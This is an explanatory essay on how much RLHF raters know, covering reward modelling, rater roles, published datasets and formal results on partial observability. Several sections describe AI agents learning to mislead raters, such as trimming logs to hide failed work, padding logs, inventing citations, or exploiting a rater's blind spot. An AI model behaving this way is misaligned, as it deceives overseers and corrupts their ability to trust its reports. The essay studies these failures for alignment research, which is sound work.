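# How Much Human Raters Should Know When Their Feedback Defines an AI's Values

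## What does it mean for raters' judgements to define an AI's values?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of what the systems produce. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models first learn to predict text from a huge collection of human writing, and at that stage they will reproduce whatever it contains, including abuse and bad advice. Developers therefore pay people to choose the better of a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more answers like those. Researchers variously call these people annotators, labellers, evaluators or overseers; "rater" here means any of them.

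The method suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as tact or helpfulness, so it can give an AI something like values. Developers collect raters' judgements, and the pattern in those judgements becomes the standard, without anyone having to write down how an answer should weigh a person's wishes against their safety. The standard therefore depends on how much the raters knew when they judged.

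Suppose a person tells a chatbot that they have taken an antidepressant for eight months, feel well, and dislike the side effects, and asks whether to stop. A rater sees two answers. Answer A is warm and brief. It congratulates the person and says that someone who feels well can reasonably stop. Answer B is longer and a little stiff. It advises against stopping suddenly, which can cause withdrawal symptoms such as dizziness and anxiety, and suggests asking the prescriber for a plan to reduce the dose in steps. A rater who knows nothing about antidepressants may well prefer A, but one who has helped patients through withdrawal probably would not.

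### From a comparison to a reward

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the simplest form of RLHF into four steps. Raters rank possible answers. Developers combine the rankings where several raters judged the same answers. They then fit a reward model, a program that can score any answer, and use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that it produces higher-scoring answers. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, but they depend on the same judgements.

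To turn comparisons into scores, developers use a statistical formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, calls it the backbone of reward modelling:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same request, and only the difference between them matters. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) notes that this is similar to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' Elo points is used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other. In that paper, raters compared short film clips of an AI's behaviour, and the researchers treated the reward as a hidden factor that explains the raters' choices.

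Suppose that 100 raters compare the two answers about the antidepressant and 70 choose A. The developers' software looks for the scores that make these choices most probable. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) describes a version in which each comparison adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice. With 70 votes against 30, the total penalty is lowest when the formula predicts A with probability 0.7, which happens when r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A real reward model is a neural network, which developers fit to many thousands of comparisons at once so that it can also score answers no rater has seen. A preference for brief reassurance about one antidepressant can therefore raise the score of brief reassurance about other medicines.

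The last step can magnify the gap. Developers usually train the language model to raise its score while penalising it for drifting from its original behaviour. If training reached the optimum, it would multiply the odds of A over B by e^(score gap / penalty weight). With a weight of 0.1, a model that began by producing A and B equally often would end up about 4,800 times as likely to produce A as B. Real training falls short of the optimum, but it can still turn a 70 to 30 split among raters into something close to a fixed habit in the model.

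### Where the missing knowledge goes

Suppose the same 100 raters learn one fact before they judge: stopping an antidepressant suddenly can cause symptoms that people easily mistake for the return of their depression. If only 20 of them still choose A, the score gap becomes ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39, and B scores well above A.

The raters may have held the same values before and after learning the fact, wanting the person to stay well and be free to decide. Their beliefs changed, but the formula does not represent beliefs separately from preferences, so a rater's ignorance affects the reward as if it were a preference. If half the raters know the fact and half do not, 45 of the 100 choose A and the gap is −0.20, a slight preference for B that neither group has.

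Nor could anyone correct for this afterwards from the usual data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) observes that an RLHF dataset typically holds the request, the candidate answers and a label for the preferred one. It doesn't record what the rater knew, looked up or misunderstood. The same paper describes the usual assumption that each answer has a fixed probability of winning under "an idealized preference process", and that disagreement among raters is noise around it. Hiring more raters reduces that kind of noise. But if most raters lack the same fact, their mistakes point the same way, and adding more raters produces the same wrong score with greater precision. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, acknowledges that the standard method has no information about the rater's systematic biases and may infer preferences badly as a result.

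Ignorance is only one of the things that affect ratings. Lambert lists tone, length, the rater's psychology and culture, the rating interface and the framing of the comparison among the influences that a reward model reduces to one number. But ignorance biases ratings in a partly predictable direction. Raters tend to prefer fluent answers even when the answers are wrong, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which recommends fact-checking and expert raters to counter this. Any rater can see that answer A is pleasant to read, but only one who knows that it should cover withdrawal can notice the omission.

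### Actual raters and idealised raters

When we say an AI follows human preferences, we could mean the preferences of actual raters or of idealised ones. Actual raters judge answers in a few minutes, using whatever they happen to know. Idealised raters are imagined people with better information, more time or better reasoning, whose judgement we take as the standard. RLHF trains on the choices of actual raters, but the case for trusting the result often relies on idealised ones. For example, hardly anyone would defend answer A by saying that raters who had never heard of withdrawal liked it.

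In the example, giving the raters one more fact shifts the difference in reward between A and B by about 2.2 points, from 0.85 in favour of A to 1.39 in favour of B. A developer could measure this shift, at least for a single fact, by informing raters and asking again. It is harder to decide how much the idealised rater should know. The idealised rater might be the actual rater after reading the leaflet in the packet, or a pharmacist, or someone who could somehow compare the next five years of the person's life with and without the drug. Philosophers have defended versions close to the last of these. Full-information accounts hold that what is good for someone is what they would want if fully informed. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better.

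The actual rater's choice may also reveal less than the formula assumes. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers and found that the field often relied on unsatisfactory assumptions about how stable, universal and objective people's preferences are. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often have no settled preference to report. If so, idealising a rater involves more than removing errors, because on some questions the actual rater has not yet formed a view that better information could correct.

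Raters' judgements define an AI's values only in a limited sense. They determine what training rewards, but the model can still end up with habits that differ from what its developers rewarded.

### What the raters are there to do

How much a rater should know depends on why developers want the rater's judgement. Coyne, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgements, supply evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Coyne works out what each role implies for choosing raters, wording their instructions, checking their work and combining their verdicts. The claims below about how much raters should know are inferences from those roles.

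A rater who *extends* the designers' views applies them to cases the designers have no time to judge. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and used agreement with their own judgements to select raters, with 75% as a soft cut-off. Such a rater mostly needs to know the designers' policy, the reasons behind it, and plenty of worked examples. Facts about antidepressants matter only as far as the designers know them or would want them to count. Read strictly, this means a rater who knows more pharmacology than the designers should set that knowledge aside, which would be a strange way to judge medical answers. But Coyne allows that designers may simply want their AI to meet some independent standard, in which case they should pick raters who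 are good at tracking it. Most designers presumably want this for medicine, so on factual questions an extending rater needs about as much knowledge as one who supplies evidence.

*Evidence* can bear on two sorts of question. One sort has answers that do not depend on anyone's opinion. Coyne's example, which is close to the antidepressant case, is whether a model has got a medication dosage right. Coyne would choose expert raters for such questions, and by the same logic they should have every relevant fact they can take in and use, except other people's verdicts. Coyne appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem, on which many moderately reliable judges make a very reliable majority. In its classic form, the theorem requires the judges to err independently, and raters who can see each other's choices or the designers' hints no longer do. Coyne makes a related complaint that, in Anthropic's 2022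 RLHF work, researchers diluted the raters' judgement with their own by discussing hard cases with them on Slack, but grants that this may have been necessary in practice.

Raters can also give evidence about what a community thinks, for instance whether it would find answer B patronising. In that role they are like the sample in an opinion poll, so they should know roughly what the community knows. If they are taught more, their answers will reflect a better-informed community than the real one. A developer might also want to learn what people would think after a good briefing, but that needs a separate sample.

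Raters with *authority* form what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature". Their verdicts bind the developers because the raters represent the population, whether or not the verdicts are correct. One of Coyne's suggested instructions asks raters whether the system should be unable to produce a given output, which tells them what their answer will do. This suggests that people who decide for others should at least know what they are deciding and what is likely to follow, just as legislators get briefings and juries hear evidence. Who writes the briefing also matters, because the writer gains some power over the result, and raters who are briefed only by the developer are not very independent of it.

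The antidepressant question involves several of these roles at once. Whether a sudden stop causes withdrawal is a matter of fact, and whether B sounds patronising is a matter of community opinion. Reasonable people continue to disagree about how far a chatbot should defer to an adult who wants to stop, and Coyne thinks extension or authority can be appropriate for such questions but evidence cannot. A single choice between A and B merges all three judgements. Coyne proposes splitting the judgement into separate dimensions and collecting each in its own way, which costs more and leaves open how to weigh the dimensions. The split is clearly attractive for deciding what raters should know, because pharmacists could settle the pharmacology and non-pharmacists could judge the deference after hearing what the pharmacists concluded.

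### Six kinds of information

Giving raters "more information" can mean quite different things. The table sorts the information a developer could supply into six kinds, with invented details for the antidepressant case.

| Kind of information | In the antidepressant case | Possible effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The request and its context | In an earlier message the person mentioned two past relapses | Answer A begins to look reckless |
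| The full record of what the AI did | Before writing A, the AI opened a web page about withdrawal | The omission no longer looks like simple ignorance |
| The AI's reasons | The AI's notes for A describe the person as anxious and a warning as likely to frighten them | Some raters forgive the omission and others mind it more |
| Relevant facts | How common withdrawal symptoms are, and what prescribing guidance recommends | B gains |
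| Consequences | How the person was doing six weeks after following the advice | Either answer could gain |
| Instructions and other people's judgements | A company rule on medical advice, or the news that four other raters chose A | The rater moves towards the rule or the majority |

These kinds of information differ in how hard they are to get and in who has them. The developer already has the request, and often the record and the reasons too, though a long task can leave more material than raters are willing to read. Someone has to find the relevant facts and check them. Informed oversight, the principle that the judge of an AI's output should know everything the AI knew in producing it, mainly concerns the record, the reasons and the facts. The consequences have not happened yet when the rater first sees the answers, so a developer must wait for them, simulate them or ask the rater to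 guess. Unlike the other kinds, instructions mostly cover what the rater should count as good, so a rater with perfect instructions may still know nothing about the drug.

### What raters get in practice

The procedures published in 2025 and 2026 give raters the request and some instructions. They vary a good deal in the facts they provide, and they seldom include a record of the AI's work or the consequences of its answers.

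NVIDIA has released one of the fullest accounts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters. The raters saw the conversation so far, up to 2,000 words of it, and two candidate replies. Those who judged science and mathematics needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. Several pages of guidelines set out five scales, with a checkbox for missing key information, and told raters to put overall helpfulness first and correctness second when choosing between replies. Raters could check facts with a search engine but could not use AI tools.

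Three to five raters judged each comparison independently. Wang and colleagues then kept the three ratings that agreed most and discarded comparisons on which even those three differed widely. This makes the data more consistent, and more accurate when the discarded ratings were careless. But when some raters know more than others, it can discard the best-informed rating. If five raters judged the antidepressant answers and only one knew about withdrawal, the filter would remove that rater's judgement.

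*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces *Community Alignment*, another large dataset from the same year, whose raters received nearly opposite instructions. Raters in five countries ranked answers under the headings "Personal Opinion Only" and "No External Influence", and the researchers asked them to avoid the influence of news articles and other sources of information. The researchers also included attention tests in the training round, in which only one answer was relevant to the request, and over the whole project they removed more than 350 raters who failed quality checks. Attention tests can catch raters who aren't reading, but not those who read carefully and don't know the subject.

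Both sets of instructions make sense in Coyne's terms, since NVIDIA wanted evidence of quality and *Community Alignment* set out to measure the spread of people's own preferences. Pooling the two datasets to train one reward model would be a problem, because the label "A preferred" alone wouldn't show whether the rater chose after checking or without consulting anything.

Neither project would have been likely to ask its raters the antidepressant question. NVIDIA told raters to flag requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice and leave them unrated. *Community Alignment* kept mental and physical health out of its prepared requests, though raters could also raise their own topics. There are good reasons for caution in both cases, but as a result two of the best-documented public datasets largely avoid a kind of question on which a rater's knowledge matters a great deal.

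OpenAI asked the public more directly about values in *Collective alignment* (2025), for which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of a series of contentious requests. The aim was to compare their views with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written statement of how its models should behave, and to revise it, but participants did not review the Spec itself. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of an AI model applying the Spec. OpenAI then weighed their preferences against considerations that participants could not see, such as whether a permissive rule could enable mass manipulation. It acknowledged that participants had judged each behaviour in isolation, and that better methods would need more context and more time for deliberation. These people were supplying evidence, by Coyne's distinctions, and OpenAI, which had more of the facts, kept final authority.

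A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), looked at the reasons behind the rankings. After ranking the answers, each participant scored six criteria from −10 to 10, according to how much a good answer should meet or avoid them, and could add their own. After cleaning, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 requests. In a later test, a given rater preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, so the criteria capture part of people's choices but miss a good deal. They are more useful than a click for finding gaps in raters' knowledge. If no participant's criteria for the antidepressant question mentioned withdrawal, for example, a developer could see that and ask why.

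Lists of criteria like these, or rubrics, have become one of the two main forms of human supervision for tasks without a checkable answer, alongside pairwise preferences, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026). Experts write some rubrics. Developers derive others from a reference answer, often on the assumption that the result is about as informative as an expert's rubric. Other methods, surveyed in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), have a language model judge responses against written principles. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* is a long document of such principles, describing the values the company intends for its model Claude. In training, Fortune (2026) reports, Claude uses the principles to critique and revise its own responses, which reduces the reliance on human feedback. With all these methods, the problem of missing knowledge shifts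 from the raters to whoever writes the criteria or principles. A rubric written by someone who had never heard of withdrawal will favor answer A as reliably as an uninformed rater would, and it will be applied to many more conversations.

Projects also differ on whether raters should have AI help. NVIDIA's contractors took measures to stop raters using language models, and the *Community Alignment* researchers removed people they suspected of using them. Other researchers train models to write critiques of AI answers, which could point a rater to the missing warning in A. Low pay can also leave raters little time to check facts. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) paid online workers one US cent per comparison to match two answers to a pair of numerical weights for helpfulness and verbosity, though these comparisons tested a finished method and were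 not training data.

It is hard to tell how typical any of this is of the leading laboratories. Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that almost all the papers they reviewed on steering language models had relied on crowdworkers. RTInsights' *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning* describes the Model Spec as a guide for the people who carry out RLHF. According to Lambert, however, the detailed instructions that laboratories agree with their contractors normally stay private, and outsiders cannot check whether a trained model reflects them. As of 2026, according to RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic no credit for disclosing rater instructions because it is unclear whether those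 in its older papers are still in use. The average company score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, although the index had also added indicators and companies. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a rater at one of these companies who is given the antidepressant question has a prescribing guide to consult.

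## What does an AI learn when raters see only part of what it did?

Raters seldom get a record of the AI's work. This may not matter much for a short written answer, but AI systems increasingly work as agents that search the web, run programs and edit files before they report back. A rater who reads only the report misses most of what the agent did. Researchers call this partial observability.

In 2017, OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from raters who watched it on video. Lang and Forré (2025) recall in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that the raters sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought it was holding the ball. The raters wanted the hand to grasp the ball, but the software credited their approval to what the hand had actually done, so training rewarded the hand for being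 in front of the ball without holding it.

### The return that raters believe in

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model this problem mathematically. A *state sequence*, s, is everything that happens while the agent works. Its *return*, G(s), is the total value the rater would give it with a full view. The rater sees only an *observation*, O(s), such as a log or a video, and several state sequences can produce the same observation. After seeing an observation o, the rater forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each state sequence that might have produced it. The belief can be unreasonable, since the model requires only that the probabilities add up to one.

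The rater then values the observation at the average return under that belief:

$$V(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

The rater's choice between two observations follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with V in place of the score. Standard RLHF software is designed as if the rater saw everything, so it attaches the rater's choice to the state sequences that actually occurred and learns the return G_obs(s) = V(O(s)) instead of the correct return, G(s).

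An agent's *policy*, π, is its rule for choosing actions. The rater cares about J(π), the average of G over everything the policy leads to. Training instead maximises J_obs(π), the average of G_obs, so the AI learns to produce whatever the rater believes is good. Lang and colleagues prove this assuming unlimited comparison data and observations that depend only on the state, and they extend the result to Direct Preference Optimization.

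The rater can err in two directions about a state sequence:

$$E^{+}(s) = \max(0,\; G_{obs}(s) - G(s)) \qquad E^{-}(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{obs}(s))$$

E⁺ is the *overestimation error* and E⁻ the *underestimation error*. Averaging both over a policy gives a simple identity:

$$J_{obs}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

So a policy can score better because its work is better, because raters overestimate it more, or because they underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues name the two ways this can go wrong, each defined relative to a reference policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than the reference's. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its true return J are both lower than the reference's.

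A policy is "deceptive" in this sense if it produces false beliefs and scores better, even without any intention to deceive. Overjustification is less obviously a fault, since the rater ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser going over last week's work. The adviser learns more about that work, but they never discuss what to do next.

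Their main theorem compares a policy that is best by the true return J but not by J_obs with one that is best by J_obs but not by J. The second policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, relative to the first. Moving from the first policy to the second raises J_obs and lowers J. By the identity, average overestimation minus average underestimation must then grow, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall.

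The theorem assumes a single rater whose values never change and who weighs probabilities correctly given the belief. Real raters presumably fall short of this. But the theorem does not establish how often the two best policies differ, or how much value is lost when they do.

### An agent that keeps its own log

A small example with invented numbers shows how the rater's beliefs affect the result. An office asks an agent to copy its customer records to a new system overnight. The copy succeeds 80% of the time, however the agent keeps its log. In the morning a rater sees the log and nothing else. The agent has three options:

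- **Ordinary log.** The agent records errors only, so a successful copy leaves the log blank.
- **Trimmed log.** The agent leaves errors out, so the log is blank whatever happened.
- **Padded log.** The agent records errors and, after a successful copy, adds pages of detail to prove that it worked.

A successful copy is worth 10. A failure is worth −5 if it appears in the log and −10 if it doesn't, because then nobody knows to repeat the job. Having to read a padded log lowers the value of a success to 8. The true average returns are 7 for the ordinary log (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5), 6 for the trimmed log and 5.4 for the padded one, so the ordinary log is best for the office.

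The rater cannot tell whether a blank log hides a failure. The rater's *suspicion* is the probability they assign to a hidden failure. At a suspicion of 5%, the rater values a blank log at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. The table shows the average return the rater expects at different levels of suspicion, with the option that training would favour in bold.

| Suspicion of a blank log | Ordinary log | Trimmed log | Padded log |
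|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.2 | **9.0** | 5.4 |
| 20% | 3.8 | **6.0** | 5.4 |
| 30% | 2.2 | 4.0 | **5.4** |
| 50% | −1.0 | 0.0 | **5.4** |
| *True return* | *7.0* | *6.0* | *5.4* |

When the rater's suspicion is below 23%, training favours the trimmed log. This is deceptive inflation. At 5% suspicion, the rater believes the return is 9, but the office gets 6. Above 23%, training favours the padded log. The rater is then right about every outcome, but the return falls to 5.4, which is overjustification. Training never favours the ordinary log, because the agent does better by making every log blank if a blank log looks good, and by supplying proof if it looks bad.

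In the 20% row, the rater's suspicion is accurate for an agent that trims its logs, because one trimmed log in five hides a failure. The rater therefore values that agent's work correctly, at 6. Training still favours trimming, because the rater is just as suspicious of blank logs from an agent that reports every error. To reward the ordinary log, the rater would have to know which kind of log the agent keeps. Lang and colleagues show that if the rater knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly from it, J_obs would equal J and the problem would disappear, but they consider this unrealistic.

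Lang and colleagues work through two cases of their own, in which an agent installs software. In the first, a successful installation always leaves a line in the log, and enough suspicion from the rater leads the agent to log honestly. The threshold is 5/(5 + r), where r is how much more the rater dislikes a hidden failure than a reported one. But if the installation is so likely to fail that the agent shouldn't attempt it, the same suspicion leads the agent to attempt it anyway, because a log that doesn't mention it looks like a cover-up. In the second case, which involves padding, the agent responds to a trusting rater by skipping the work and letting the rater assume that it succeeded quietly. Lang and colleagues also trained simulated agents on both cases, and the agents changed behaviour where the theory predicted, except in four settings of the second case.

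### Does training mislead real raters?

The theorem describes the best policy that training could find. Real training stops well short of that, so experiments are needed to show whether it goes far enough to produce a model that misleads people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure this, using about 150 hours of human judgement.

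The study used two tasks. In the first, 35 raters, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The raters could in principle see everything they needed, but they lacked time. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), far more than most people can read in three minutes.

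The models were small, with about seven billion parameters. Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model once with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward model built from general chatbot comparisons. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because they had found that their raters mostly wrote simple tests.

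| Task and source of reward | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot comparisons | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the models were trained, raters approved of their outputs more often, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three rows, but the models were hardly any more accurate. In the first row, the raters' judgments became worse than chance. If a correct output is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, accepting a wrong output is an overestimation error, so these figures fit the definition of deceptive inflation, with the untrained model as the reference.

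Wen and colleagues checked some other explanations. Between 71% and 90% of individual raters got worse, depending on the row, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. Raters of programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, 558 seconds against 540. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. The researchers did not vary the raters' skill or test any feedback other than a verdict of right or wrong.

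Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since reviewed the code behind this result and reported major bugs in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They argue that these bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without achieving what it stands for. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. The other experiments remain unsettled, but the figures in the table are now weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general point that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

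*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of invented references in AI answers, describes this work as the closest earlier result. Citations are a good everyday example of partial observability because a rater can read every word of an answer without learning whether a source exists. According to the study, only checking reveals the difference between an answer that looks sourced and one that is. Checking is expensive, and developers skip it when they collect preferences. A warm answer about stopping an antidepressant would look even better with a reference to a prescribing guide, and few raters would look it up.

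Other evidence comes from simulated raters. Lang and Forré mention an experiment in which a language model changed a file that the simulated rater could not see, so that an unfinished checklist seemed complete. In another, the simulated overseer could not tell whether an agent had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad, and the agent learned to approach the ghost. Researchers built the blind spot into both experiments, so the results are evidence that training can lead a model to exploit a gap in what raters see. They don't show how common such gaps are, or how much damage they do in commercial systems.

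People also disagree about how much a biased reward matters. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue, discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that raters' errors are regular and predictable, so a system that learns faithfully from ratings also learns the errors. One participant asks why a reward that is slightly off in a known direction should be catastrophic when most of what it rewards is good. The other replies that an approximation is safe only if it is roughly right everywhere, and that in some situations people's ratings are very far from what they want.

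The log example partly supports the reply. Suppose a developer tests the rater who has 5% suspicion on an agent that keeps an ordinary log. The rater looks excellent, undervaluing each success by 1 point and valuing failures correctly. After training, the agent trims its logs, and the same rater overvalues each failure by 19 points. The test was accurate for the agent's original behaviour, but training then moved the agent to the one behaviour that the rater badly misjudged. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* describes how this process can build on itself. Training discourages the misrepresentations that raters catch and reinforces those they miss, so the ones that remain become harder to catch. Still, the office in the example loses only one point out of seven. Whether the loss is ever catastrophic depends on what an agent can do out of the rater's sight, which the theorem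 does not address.

### Can training allow for what raters did not know?

Standard RLHF goes wrong here because it is built on the assumption that the rater saw everything. A developer who knew what the rater believed could instead interpret the ratings in light of that belief. In the robot-hand case, the developer would treat the rater's approval as approval of a grasp and reward grasping.

Lang and colleagues asked how far this could work if the developer knew the rater's beliefs exactly. Take the rater with 20% suspicion, who values a blank log at 6. The developer now knows that

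$$0.8 \times (\text{value of success}) + 0.2 \times (\text{value of hidden failure}) = 6$$

The true values, 10 and −10, satisfy this equation. The values 5 and 10 also satisfy it, but under them an agent should hide its failures and has no reason to avoid causing them. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't help, because both pairs predict the same ratings.

Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the *ambiguity*. They prove that any return function that fits the feedback equals the true one plus a constant plus a function that averages to zero under every belief the rater forms. In the example, that function subtracts 5 from the value of success and adds 20 to the value of a hidden failure, so its average under the rater's belief is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 20 = 0.

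The developer can remove the ambiguity by finding situations in which the rater's beliefs differ. Suppose a second agent has a record of leaving out errors, so the rater thinks there is a 60% chance that its blank logs hide a failure. The rater values those logs at −2, which gives a second equation: 0.4 × (value of success) + 0.6 × (value of hidden failure) = −2. Only a value of 10 for success and −10 for hidden failure satisfies both equations. The developer can therefore work out what the rater values, even though the rater never found out what happened in any single case.

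Lang and colleagues compared this approach with standard RLHF in four settings, in a small test using simulated raters with known beliefs. Standard RLHF failed to find the best policy in any of them. Accounting for the rater's beliefs led to the best policy in three, and ambiguity explained the failure in the fourth. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, since their theory predicted ambiguity there too.

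### Beliefs about features

No real rater assigns a probability to every possible history behind a log of several thousand lines. Lang and Forré therefore assume that people think in *features*, such as whether a program is simple or has a security flaw. The value of what happened is the sum of the amounts of each feature, weighted by how much the rater cares about each one. The rater uses the same weights, but applies them to the features they believe are present. A *belief model* specifies the features, the amount of each in what happened, and the amount the rater believes is there. It can also exclude implausible weights in advance.

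The theory also extends to raters who see everything but understand only some of it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rater gives the warm, brief answer about stopping an antidepressant +2 because they notice its warmth but not the missing warning about withdrawal. In another conversation, the person asks directly about withdrawal and an equally warm answer ignores the question. This time the rater notices the omission and gives the answer −1. If the developer knows what the rater noticed in each case, they can infer weights of +2 for warmth and −3 for a missing warning. The first answer is then worth −1 by the rater's own standards, although the rater gave it +2.

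The calculation depends on the second conversation. Lang and Forré give an example with computer code. If a rater never notices a security flaw in any program, the ratings contain no information about how the rater feels about such flaws, and are compatible even with a reward function that favours them. If the rater notices the flaw in one program, the developer can learn how much it matters to the rater and apply that weight to programs where the rater missed the flaw. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when the feedback leaves no ambiguity. This requires raters to catch each kind of flaw some of the time, but not every instance.

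A developer would still need to know which features a rater thinks in, and nobody has such a list. Lang and Forré address this with *belief model covering*. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the other allows. They prove that if a model is complete and covers the rater's real one, any weights that fit the ratings will give the correct values. The developer can then use a large set of features that can express the rater's concepts, without knowing what those concepts are.

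Meeting one of these conditions can make the other harder to meet. A larger set of features is more likely to cover the rater's, but a covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers, so it may need more varied feedback or stronger assumptions. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a hand that presses a button on a grid of four squares. The rater does not care whether the scene is rotated or mirrored. A model with separate features for every orientation covers the rater's beliefs, but the ratings leave its weights ambiguous until the developer assumes that orientation does not affect a scene's value.

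### Taking beliefs from a neural network

Lang and Forré suggest that foundation models, the large networks behind chatbots and similar systems, could supply the features. These networks turn their input into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation. Other researchers have found that simple linear calculations can recover many human concepts from those numbers. If the rater's concepts can be recovered in this way, the representation could cover the rater's belief model.

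Under the proposal, the developer first gives the network exactly what the rater saw and fits weights on its internal representation to predict the ratings. The developer then gives the network the full record of what the agent did and uses the same weights to score it. In the log example, fitting the weights to logs that report failures would make them penalize failure. They would then also penalize a failure that was trimmed from a log, because the full record includes it. A standard reward model given the full record from the start would learn the opposite, because raters had approved of blank logs that hid failures.

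This version is quite close to ordinary RLHF, and Lang and Forré recommend it when the rater only lacks information. The method is harder to apply when the rater sees everything but misunderstands it. The network's first step must then reproduce the rater's misunderstanding, or the weights will be assigned to things the rater never noticed. Lang and Forré suggest instructing the network to think like a typical rater, training it further to do so, or using a copy saved earlier in its training, when it was less capable.

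They describe this as the most speculative part of the proposal, and it does look fragile. Researchers can sometimes detect from a network's internal representation that a statement is false even while the network asserts it, so an instruction to think like a rater might change the network's output without changing the representation. Some evidence points the other way. A network trained to predict people's behaviour in psychology experiments developed representations that also predicted their brain activity. An early copy of a network certainly has blind spots, but there is no particular reason to expect them to match those of a tired person on a three-minute deadline.

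The guarantees also have a technical gap, because they assume that raters give each observation a numerical value. Developers usually collect comparisons instead, which determine the values only up to a constant. For typical networks, this breaks the proof. Experiments are needed to find out how much this matters in practice.

### When the belief model is wrong

Everything above depends on having the rater's beliefs roughly right. Lang and colleagues prove that where there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs produce only small errors in the inferred values. But their limit on the error becomes very loose when the rater's beliefs hardly differ from one situation to another.

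The log example shows how much this can matter. The developer again uses blank logs from two agents to work out the values of a success and a hidden failure, which are really 10 and −10. In both rows of the table, the developer overestimates the rater's suspicion of the first agent by 5 percentage points and underestimates it for the second by 10 points.

| True suspicion of the two agents | Assumed suspicion | Inferred value of success | Inferred value of hidden failure |
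|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 60% | 25% and 50% | 14 | −18 |
| 20% and 30% | 25% and 20% | −4 | 36 |

In the first row, the values are exaggerated but in the right order, so training on them would select the ordinary log, which is the best one. In the second row, the developer mixes up the two agents and concludes that the rater values hidden failures highly. An agent trained on those values would do best by failing deliberately and concealing it. Standard RLHF, which doesn't model beliefs, would have done less harm. Lang and colleagues found that even when the developer knows the rater's beliefs perfectly, some return functions that fit the feedback can lead to worse policies than standard RLHF if ambiguity remains.

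Ratings alone cannot show which model of the raters' beliefs is right. A low rating for a blank log could come from a suspicious rater who mildly dislikes hidden failures, or from a trusting rater who strongly dislikes them. Lang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a system cannot learn both how people choose and what they value from their choices without further assumptions. Information about raters' beliefs has to come from another source, such as asking them what they think happened.

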